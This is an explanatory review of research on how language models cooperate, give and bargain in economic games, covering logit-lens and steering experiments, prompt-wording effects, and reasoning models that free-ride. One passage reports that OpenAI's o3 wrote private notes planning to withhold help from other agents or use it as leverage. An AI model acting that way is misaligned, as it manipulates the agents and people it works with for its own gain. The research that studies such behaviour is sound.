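A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds adjustments to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

A technique called the logit lens applies that final conversion earlier, to the list as it stands after each layer. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared only the two action words:

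reading = p("Cooperate") / [p("Cooperate") + p("Defect")]

A reading above 0.5 favours cooperation. The researchers averaged the readings over 50 prompts, each with an invented history in which both players had repeatedly defected.

In Llama-3-8B, the readings favoured defection through the first 24 layers. They then rose steeply to 0.95 for cooperation one layer before the end, and fell to 0.39 at the last layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a "cooperative override" and the final drop a correction. On their account, this small model defects because its last layer cancels the override.

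They also examined the base version of the same model. Its reading was already above 0.60 by layer 13, reached about 0.99 near the end and never fell back. The researchers conclude that post-training restrains a lean towards cooperation that was already there, because the base model should have shown less of it if post-training had created it. They suggest that the model absorbed this lean from human writing, whose tone is mostly cooperative. They present this as an interpretation, and they didn't vary the training text or check what it contained.

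The comparison of base and post-trained versions is also less precise than it appears, because the researchers tested the base model with an earlier set of prompts. On those prompts, the post-trained model's peak was about 0.80 instead of 0.95. They don't report any games played by the base model. The result agrees with the high average cooperation that Liu and colleagues found in base models, but in both cases the models may have preferred the word "Cooperate" rather than cooperation itself. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos list Cooperate first in the prompt and report no version of this game with the order reversed.

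Another difficulty is that the reading compares two words that the model was unlikely to write next. The prompts included an instruction to think step by step before answering, and they left out the chat format used in the games. In the published sample continuations, Llama-3-8B's next words were "Please respond with your answer". Comparing two unlikely words may be why the reading ends at 0.39 for a model that cooperates only 2 per cent of the time in actual play.

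### Does the last-layer correction predict behaviour?

The two largest models showed the same late rise. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the reading peaked at 0.97 and then fell to 0.82. In Qwen2.5-72B, it fell as low as 0.13 in the middle layers, rose to 0.97 and ended at 0.59. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that the size of the final correction matches how the three models behave when they reason before choosing. The next table tests that claim against estimates of cooperation after reasoning. The estimates are based on the Nash distances and assume that both copies cooperated equally often.

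| Model | Peak reading | Final reading | Cooperation, one-word answers | Cooperation after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.39 | 2% | about 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.97 | 0.59 | 100% | about 15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.82 | 100% | about 0% |

The claim doesn't hold. Llama-3-70B had the highest final reading but cooperated least after reasoning. Its Nash distance in that condition was 0.00. The researchers correctly describe this score as close to equilibrium when they report the games, but they call it full cooperation when they compare it with the lens readings.

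The readings fit the one-word answers better, because the two models that always cooperated finished above 0.5 and the one that defected finished below it. But with only three models, the defector would have the lowest reading one time in three by chance. Also, the prompts used to get the readings were written for the reasoning condition, where the readings don't match the models' answers.

### Turning cooperation up and down

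A pattern in the readings may accompany a choice without causing it. To test for a cause, the researchers changed the residual stream of Llama-3-8B and measured the effect on the reading. This required a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers in the stream. They had calculated one by averaging the stream after layer 22 for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

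In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of this direction while the model runs:

new stream = old stream + α × direction

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this at three layers and every token in the prompt. With α at −5, the reading for cooperation fell from 0.39 to 0.005. It rose to 0.51 at +5, 0.82 at +10 and 0.97 at +15. The model's text was already deteriorating at +10, and at ±20 it collapsed into repetition.

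Clamping is a more precise test. If s is the amount of the direction already in the stream, the researcher replaces it with a chosen value c:

new stream = old stream + (c − s) × direction

For example, if s is 4 and c is 10, the researcher adds six units of the direction. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this at one layer and only for the last token. They tried twenty values of c from −30 to +30. The reading rose with each increase in c, from 0.00 to 0.925, and the model's text stayed fluent throughout.

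This shows that changing one component can control the balance between the two words in this model. The researchers didn't have the model play any games with the clamp in place, so the clamp's effect on its moves is unknown. They also ran these interventions only on Llama-3-8B, the one model of the four that normally defects.

The direction has been hard to reproduce. The researchers repeated the extraction with three new samples of prompts and got three directions that were nearly identical to one another but almost unrelated to the original. They also tried three random directions. The table shows the reading at the two extreme clamp values; without intervention, the reading was 0.39.

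| Direction | Clamped at −30 | Clamped at +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| New extraction A | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New extraction B | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| New extraction C | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Random 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Random 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Random 3 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the new directions as nearly inert under clamping. These directions barely raised cooperation, but clamping them at −30 almost eliminated it. The random directions are a bigger problem for the argument. Two of the three moved the reading almost as far as the original direction did. They moved it the opposite way, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. Clamps this large may disturb the model enough to shift the balance between two unlikely words whichever direction is clamped. The original direction still has its smooth rise across all twenty values in its favor, but the study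 gives only the extreme values for the others, so we can't tell how unusual that is.

It is also doubtful that the direction represents cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied it to the stag hunt, where hunting the stag is the cooperative choice. In this game, two players earn 4 each if both hunt the stag, a player who hunts it alone earns nothing, and anyone who hunts a hare earns 3. Steering that made the model favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma made it favour the hare. The researchers reasonably take this as proof that the direction doesn't merely encode the word "Defect", but a general push towards cooperation should have made the model favour the stag. The direction gave no usable control in two other games.

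The researchers also checked whether specific attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, might be responsible. Switching off the five heads that focused most on the opponent's past moves changed the reading by only 0.04, while switching off every head in one layer changed it by 0.22. Those five heads therefore aren't responsible for the effect, although others might be.

### Steering generosity in other models

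Better evidence for a shared generous tendency comes from steering experiments that measured how much money a model gave. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) extracted an altruism direction from Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the model instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest, then had it answer 50 everyday moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping colleagues. The direction was the average difference between the two sets of answers, so it was computed without using the games in which they later tested it.

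Without steering, the model gave an average of $15 out of $100 in a dictator game. With moderate steering towards altruism, it gave up to $55. Steering it away from altruism worked poorly, and strong steering in that direction increased its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. The response could also have been weak because the model gave only $15 to begin with, which left little to cut.

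Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say their override explains this imbalance, because steering upwards strengthens an active process while steering downwards can only suppress it. But their own results show the reverse, since a step of −5 almost eliminated cooperation while a step of +5 raised it by only about 12 percentage points.

Steering can also change what a model says more than what it does. In a game about making amends, strong steering tripled the altruism rating that another language model gave the answers, but raised the amount offered by only half. When steered along a separate direction for forgiveness, Qwen sounded more forgiving in a trust game but sent less money, because its answers recommended small sums as a careful way to rebuild trust. A friendly explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model will play generously.

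Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two prompts for a dictator game, identical except that one called the decision-maker "generous" and the other "selfish". The model gave 49.1 per cent with "generous" and 22.1 per cent with "selfish". With neither word, it gave 46.4 per cent, far above the 28 per cent or so that people give.

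The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into separate features, each active for only some kinds of text. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the two prompts. To test whether these features affected giving, they ran the generous prompt but replaced some of the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the features most active in multi-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing features more active in quick, associative tasks cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features cut it by 0.6.

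Features linked to words such as "split" and "equal" also belonged mainly to the reasoning group. In this model, generous giving seems to depend more on features for working through a problem than on features for emotional tone. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two groups are only labels based on test questions and don't prove that the model has fast and slow modes of thought.

A single direction built from these features also changed the model's behaviour in games the researchers hadn't used to find it. It raised or lowered contributions to a public good, offers in an ultimatum game and the smallest offer the model would accept. In a trust game, where the model invests money and relies on another player to return some, the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of the endowment, or fell to 2.8 per cent when the researchers reversed the direction. The direction barely changed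 the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it didn't simply make the model produce larger numbers.

This is compatible with the behavioural evidence against a single agreeable trait. Strengthening one pattern inside a model can make it more generous in every game, even if the model normally uses that pattern more in some games than in others. Llama-3.1 gave almost half its money in the dictator game but invested less than a fifth in the trust game, although only the investment could bring something back. Researchers also found the pattern by contrasting a generous character with a selfish one, which fits the idea that the prompt and later training select among characters the model learned to imitate.

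Other work suggests that such steering isn't limited to one or two models. *MetaSteer* (2026) tested a steering method on prosocial, self-interested and antisocial targets in three model families, and the method beat the alternatives it was compared with in five of six settings. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also cite a 2026 study by Ji Ma in which directions linked to demographic traits changed how much models gave in dictator games. None of these experiments shows where a model's usual generosity came from, because a direction can control a habit whether pretraining or post-training produced it.

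### Circle and Square

Prompts are a cruder way to change behaviour than steering. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects on risky choices, while changing the steering strength has smoother effects. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured the effect of wording by altering the prisoner's dilemma prompt one step at a time. The table shows how often one of the two copies cooperated, averaged over repeated games.

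| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the statement of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Without the name of the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the name, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square as labels | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

When the choices were labelled Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated nearly all the time. The name of the game, the statement of the equilibrium and the size of the payoffs made little difference. When the labels were Circle and Square, the same models cooperated only 36 to 52 per cent of the time. The near-constant cooperation evidently came from the words, and not simply from the models working out its value from the payoffs.

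These models still cooperated without the words, at rates of 36 to 52 per cent. That is well above the equilibrium, although a model choosing at random would also cooperate about half the time. The rates also depended heavily on how the researchers turned probabilities into answers. When the models always gave their most likely answer, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round even with Circle and Square, while Qwen2.5-32B did so in only 8 per cent. Each model was run only once this way.

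The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, responded in the opposite way, defecting when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and often cooperating when it didn't. Changing the name couldn't affect any calculation from the payoffs, so the model may have recognised the game and given the textbook answer. In this model, too, the final lens reading is a poor guide to behaviour. The readings hardly changed across the four prompts with the usual labels, ending between 0.36 and 0.39, while cooperation ranged from 2 to 100 per cent.

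With Circle and Square, the late rise in the readings disappeared. In six other games with the same neutral labels, the shape of the curve depended on which label the prompt listed first, not on the game or on how the model played. This supports the researchers' view that the rise does not occur without the words. It also suggests that the lens picks up superficial features of a prompt as well as strategic choices.

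### Forty-eight unfamiliar games

A model may still recognise a famous game from its structure when the labels are changed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos therefore generated 48 games with random payoffs and labelled the actions Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas, with the same basic structure as the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated far less in these than in the named game.

| Model | Cooperation in the six dilemmas |
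|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0–95% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7–39% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4–11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0–1% |

Qwen2.5-72B, which always cooperated in the original game, hardly ever did so here. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95 per cent of the time in one dilemma, 31 per cent in another and almost never in the other four.

The labels may not explain the whole drop, because most of these dilemmas also offered less reason to cooperate. In the original game, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation triples each player's payoff, from 1 to 3. In one of the random dilemmas, the same move raises the first player's payoff only from 5 to 6 and the second's from 6 to 7. The first player had less to gain from cooperation in five of the six dilemmas than in the original game, as measured by the efficiency ratio, (R − P)/R, which also helps to predict cooperation among people. A fairer test of the labels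 would use the same random payoffs with both sets.

Even without the words, the models usually didn't come close to equilibrium play. Across all 48 games, Qwen2.5-72B's choices came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent, Qwen2.5-32B's in 17 per cent, Llama-3-8B's in 8 per cent and Llama-3-70B's in none. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models don't lack competence and that a circuit triggered by words suppresses equilibrium play. Results from their random games suggest that most of the models also lack competence, at least when they must answer in one word.

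### One defector ends the cooperation

Wording alone isn't always enough to keep a model cooperating. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also had different models play each other, in all twelve combinations of model and seat. With the original wording and one-word answers, any two of the larger models cooperated in every round, but cooperation collapsed whenever Llama-3-8B was one of the players.

The Nash distance in these mixed pairs was between 0.07 and 0.09. Even if the larger model made every cooperative move, it cooperated in only about three of the 50 rounds on average, so it must have started defecting almost as soon as its partner did. This is much closer to tit-for-tat or grim trigger than to unconditional generosity, even though the prompt contained the word "Cooperate" throughout.

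The larger models were therefore not very exploitable in this game. Llama-3-8B could earn 5 points in each of the first few rounds and then about 1 point a round, for a total of roughly 60, compared with 150 if both players had cooperated. The researchers describe defection as contagious in mixed populations, but they tested only pairs. In a larger group, cooperative models might still do well by cooperating with one another if they can respond to each player separately, which an ordinary public goods game doesn't allow.

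### Why do some newer models cooperate without the words?

Affonso's experiments used arbitrary letters instead of these labels, so cooperation should have been rare if it depended on the labels. Some of the 25 models defected nearly every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most rounds and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash in 49.4 per cent of rounds. Claude wasn't choosing at random, because it usually copied its opponent's last move.

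The conflict is smaller for older models. Llama 3.3 70B, the closest model to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's Llama-3-70B, cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time in Affonso's games and responded to its opponents erratically. We would expect roughly this from a model that needs familiar words to settle on cooperation. Newer models may have learned to recognise a prisoner's dilemma from the standard payoffs in Affonso's main version.

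Another possibility is that the models supply the word "cooperate" themselves when the labels leave it out. Affonso collected the explanations models wrote while choosing, and in one published example a model writes that it will cooperate and then picks option J. Opus 4.6 used the word "cooperate" 8.2 times per 1,000 words, Gemini 3 Pro 6.4 times, Llama 3.3 70B 2.3 times and GPT-5 Nano 1.1 times. Their cooperation rates fall in the same order. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models had no room to translate the labels when they could answer only "Circle" or "Square".

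However, the word counts may be a result of cooperation rather than its cause, since a model that plans to cooperate is likely to say so. And when Llama-3-70B wrote out its reasons in the named game, it stopped cooperating almost entirely. If the words a model writes for itself do trigger cooperation, the reasoning around them must be able to override that effect.

The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to labels. Affonso gave the models no general instruction to be rational or to maximise their payoff, while Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did. Affonso's most capable models played only against fixed strategies, many of which reward cooperation, whereas the models given the labels Circle and Square played against copies of themselves, which were equally erratic. Affonso's rates also combine the prisoner's dilemma with six other games.

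Researchers could separate these explanations by having a newer model play the same game in four versions, pairing familiar or neutral labels with one-word answers or written reasons. If the model stopped cooperating only when neutral labels were combined with one-word answers, it would probably be supplying the familiar words itself when it wrote out its reasons. If it cooperated in all four versions and still responded to its opponent's moves, its cooperation wouldn't depend on the vocabulary.

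## Does step-by-step reasoning make models less generous?

When Llama-3-70B wrote out its reasons in the named prisoner's dilemma, it went from always cooperating to almost never doing so. Most leading models are now reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. If these steps usually make models less generous, newer models may be more prone to free-riding than to the excessive giving seen in older ones.

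### Making one model think for longer

Li and Shirado isolated the effect of reasoning by varying how much GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, reasoned in their one-round public goods game. If the model contributed its 100 points, it lost 50 overall and each of the other three players gained 50. The prompt gave it no goal.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered in a single step. Li and Shirado then made it list a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing. Five or six steps cut contributions by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps the model contributed in 33 per cent of trials. In a separate test, they let the model answer and then told it, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Contributions fell by 57.7 per cent, to roughly 40 per cent of trials.

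The effect of reflection is harder to interpret, because a request to respond again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4o nearly always gave at first, so almost any change of answer meant giving less. Random choice doesn't explain why it gave only 33 per cent of the time after reflection, because a model that picked its second answer at random would give half the time.

Li and Shirado describe one five-step chain in which the model clarified its objective, worked through both options, compared the outcomes and then made sure to protect its own interests. The prompt included no instruction to be self-interested, and the model adopted that goal while reasoning.

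### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers, running 100 trials of each game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who receives double.

| Model | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
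| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version gave less in all twelve comparisons, but only Claude's two rows show the same model with reasoning switched off and on. Its contributions to the public good fell by six percentage points. The much larger drops at OpenAI and Google could come from differences in training as well as from reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model can be uncooperative without long reasoning.

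The reasoning models were not purely selfish either. In the dictator game they gave at least as much as people do on average.

Three further games measured punishment, which also requires the player to give something up and can benefit others by discouraging bad behaviour. In the first, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who had failed to return a favour. In the second, it could give up the same amount to punish someone who had taken points from a third player. In the third, the ultimatum game, it could punish a low offer by refusing it. OpenAI's o1 punished 59 per cent of the time in the second game, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, however, punished more than DeepSeek-V3 in two of the three games. It always punished in the second game, and in the ultimatum game it demanded at least 22 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3 would accept 10. A purely selfish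 model would not have punished the taker or refused a low offer.

To see how reasoning models affect a group, Li and Shirado ran ten rounds of the public goods game with every mix of GPT-4o and o1. They report average earnings of 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures match a group's total gain compared with everyone keeping all their points, a gain that can't exceed 4,000. If that is what they measure, the GPT-4o groups achieved 98 per cent of the possible gain and the o1 groups 18.5 per cent.

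In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. GPT-4o gave less after playing with o1, and o1 gave more after playing with GPT-4o. It is hard to say whether o1's low contributions were a mistake. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain giving if the chance of another round is at least one third, but the models were told only that future interaction was uncertain.

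### What happens when players can reward and punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* adapted an experiment in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy picked a group and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group then had 20 more tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

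Sanctions can make free-riding unprofitable. If all seven copies join the sanctioning group, each contributed token returns about 0.23 to the contributor, so a player gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. If the other six each spend one token to punish that player, the player loses 18. But punishment creates its own dilemma, because each member would prefer the others to pay for it.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less | Pattern over time |
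|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | No change |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | No change |
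| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | Increasingly uncooperative |

The four ordinary models sustained cooperation and the reasoning models did not. Llama contributed slightly more than the 18.3 tokens people gave in the original experiment. But people used more punishments than rewards, while all the models did the reverse.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders" fits o1-mini best, because its contributions eventually fell to zero. It doesn't fit o3-mini well, because that model's average contribution rose with each increase across its three reasoning settings. This result is tentative because the researchers ran the highest setting only once. That setting also produced more free-riding and heavy punishment, so its players earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed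 or punished.

The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the reasons the players gave. The increasingly cooperative models made arguments about cooperation 63 percentage points more often than o1-mini, which appealed to Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than they did.

### Newer models defect without long reasoning too

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o alongside newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In four one-round dilemmas, all the newer models defected nearly every time, and turning off Gemini's reasoning made little difference. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, although it contributed to the public good in only about 20 per cent of cases.

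These prompts told each model to maximise its own points, so defecting was the correct answer. The results therefore don't show how generous the models would be without that instruction. GPT-4o gave far more often in Li and Shirado's game, which had the same marginal per-capita return but set no goal. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o also reasoned before it chose, so either the instruction or the reasoning could have reduced its giving.

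The researchers then added four kinds of support for cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but players see what a new partner did before. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a mediator that follows public rules, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise defect".
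- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can make cooperation the selfish choice. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If a contract requires any defector to pay the other player 2, a lone defector earns 1 and the cooperator earns 2. Each player then earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

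The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved. The right-hand column shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more.

| Support | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not tested |
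| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Competition drove out the more cooperative models unless repetition, mediation or contracts supported cooperation, in which case it drove out the models that cooperated poorly. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall and GPT-4o did worst by a wide margin, so the stronger models were better at cooperating when it benefited them. They usually justified cooperating by citing their own earnings or equilibrium play. Tewolde and colleagues report that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

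In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the chance of another round was 80 per cent, well above the 50 per cent needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Yet GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often free-rode in the first round of the public goods game, even when the game was repeated. The models did even worse when their partners changed, and they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

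Letting models talk to each other can also help them cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), leading reasoning models never cooperated in a repeated public goods game with punishment, but coordinated perfectly when they could exchange non-binding messages.

### Models that reason and still cooperate

The most recent study, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), compared three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The opponents followed one of two scripts. Generous opponents always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, while extortionate ones cooperated just enough to keep the other player interested and took the larger share.

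The reasoning models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous opponents but only 18 per cent with extortionate ones. The older models cooperated 74 per cent of the time with generous opponents. The study reports 33.4 per cent for the older models against extortionate opponents, but this appears to be an error, because it repeats another result and doesn't fit the study's overall averages. Across both kinds of opponent, each reasoning model cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds, at least as often as most of the older models.

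In the last round against a generous opponent, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation, but only sometimes if it had a bad one. Defecting in the last round earns the most points. By that standard, Claude's choice was generous, and Claude made it even after reasoning step by step.

De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the reasoning models always did. So the older models sometimes failed to cooperate by mistake, as people do when they hold money back from a public good even though giving would benefit them. Reasoning also helps when players share a goal. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a test of team coordination, one model's success rate rose from 20 per cent with reasoning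 off to 60 per cent with unlimited reasoning.

De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations of models they compared also differ in size, data and training, a weakness shared by most of Li and Shirado's comparisons. In the main runs, De Melo's team also asked the reasoning models, but not the older ones, to explain every choice.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the same open models with and without written reasoning. Groups of two or three copies of a model played up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each. In the game where reasoning reduced Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation most, with 80 earlier rounds visible, the model cooperated every time without reasoning and only 6.9 per cent of the time with it. In the public goods game, Llama contributed every time even with reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in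 the prisoner's dilemma but contributed to the public good only 4 per cent of the time, so the effect depends on the game as well as the model.

### Why might reasoning reduce giving?

One explanation is that models are generous by default and reasoning overrides this, as Li and Shirado's title suggests. If so, a model should give less as soon as it starts to reason, as GPT-4o did. But sound reasoning should favour cooperation in a long repeated game, so Llama's collapse in a game with a 99 per cent chance of continuing must have a further cause. It may have looked only at the current turn. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models in repeated games often calculated the payoffs of a single turn and defected, although they also adapted to their partner's strategy more than ordinary models did. Reasoning doesn't always reduce giving, either. Extended thinking barely changed Claude 3.7's contributions,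 and o3-mini gave more when it reasoned more.

Another possibility is that the change happens during training. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to problems, and a model might learn to treat every game as a problem whose one right answer is whatever earns it the most. It should then play selfishly even with reasoning switched off, as Gemini 3 Flash did in *CoopEval*. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that newer models defect because developers now train even non-reasoning models on written reasoning. In a repeated game, a model that has learned to maximize its earnings should cooperate as long as that earns it more, then defect at the end. GPT-5.2 fits this pattern but Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't, so training for correct answers can't be the only factor.

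Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models generous, and that reasoning techniques make them greedy because those techniques descend from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This explanation is speculative, and it fits poorly with reasoning models that cooperate fully in the harmony game.

Reasoning may also help a model recall the textbook solution. If so, the model should defect in a familiar one-round dilemma and favour tit-for-tat in a repeated one. O1-mini's appeals to Nash equilibrium fit this account, as do de Melo and colleagues' published explanations, in which all three reasoning models mention tit-for-tat. *CoopEval* withheld the games' names and the models still defected, but they could have recognised the games from the payoffs or worked out the answer without recalling it.

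The idea that models recall familiar scripts explains their defection best when defecting is a mistake. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another without losing anything, and they gained nothing by withholding help. But 39.3 per cent of the private notes that OpenAI's o3 wrote before acting contained plans to withhold help or use it as leverage, as if it were trading in a market. Those plans could have come from a familiar script about bargaining, since a correct calculation would not have produced them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes, so what a model considers when it reasons seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

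In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about the public goods game that looked ahead to later rounds. When the model could see 80 earlier rounds, this training raised its contributions from 50 to nearly 100 per cent. The training also increased cooperation in three games it did not include, among them a trust game, where the rise was from 35 to 100 per cent. The researchers had chosen the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

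## Can a model be made to bargain harder, and what else changes?

Developers who want a model to give away less can change its instructions, give it feedback on its deals, or retrain it to earn as much as possible. Retraining has produced the largest gains so far and the clearest side effects.

### Setting agreeableness with a prompt

Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) gave each copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a description that set one trait high or low. The ten resulting characters played 1,500 games against one another. In 1,000 games they divided $100, and in the other 500 they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. Both sides got nothing if they didn't agree within six rounds.

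When dividing money, disagreeable agents did very well in the deals they reached. Against agreeable opponents, they kept $67 on average if they made the first offer and $59 if they didn't. Agreeable agents were the easiest to exploit and didn't outperform any character they met. But disagreeable agents also failed to agree unusually often, and the more accommodating characters, which closed the most deals, earned the most on average.

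Agents lost less by being agreeable in the food game, because the item each side wanted most was worth least to the other. One player valued an apple at $1, a banana at $2 and a crepe at $3, and the other valued them at $3, $2 and $1. Splitting ten of each equally gives each player $30, but each gets $40 by taking all ten of its favourite item and half the bananas. The agents reached agreement in 89 per cent of these games, compared with 64 per cent when they divided money.

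*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) used similar descriptions in a dispute between a buyer who wants a full refund and a seller who wants a bad review removed. By the final turns, highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 per cent of the refund, while disagreeable buyers gave up less than 10 per cent for most of the conversation. Agreeable buyers reached a settlement 20 per cent of the time and disagreeable buyers never did. The paper doesn't name the model or give the number of conversations. Every settlement rate is a multiple of 10 per cent, so there may have been only ten conversations per character, and the difference would then be two settlements.

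Both experiments show that a prompt can raise or lower a model's agreeableness, but they don't show that agreeableness causes soft bargaining when nobody asks for it. Han and colleagues described one buyer with words such as "cooperative" and "trusting" and the other with words such as "argumentative" and "hostile", so a model that just follows instructions would concede more as the first buyer, whatever its usual habits. Neither experiment reports how a model with no assigned personality would have done in the same role, because Noh and Chang didn't include one and Han and colleagues used theirs only as the opponent.

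### Feedback on price and product

A developer can also tell a model how to judge a deal. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, built AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets in which one model buys from another. Some markets have a single seller, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation, and some offer several products. The researchers score buyers with a measure called MERIT:

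MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

Consumer surplus (CS) is the buyer's share of the surplus. Negotiation power (NP) is how far the price fell from the seller's first offer, divided by the gap between that offer and the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio (AR) measures how closely the item bought resembles the one the buyer wanted. The researchers set the weights by showing 180 people pairs of negotiations and asking which was better. MERIT predicted their choices better than profit did, scoring 0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

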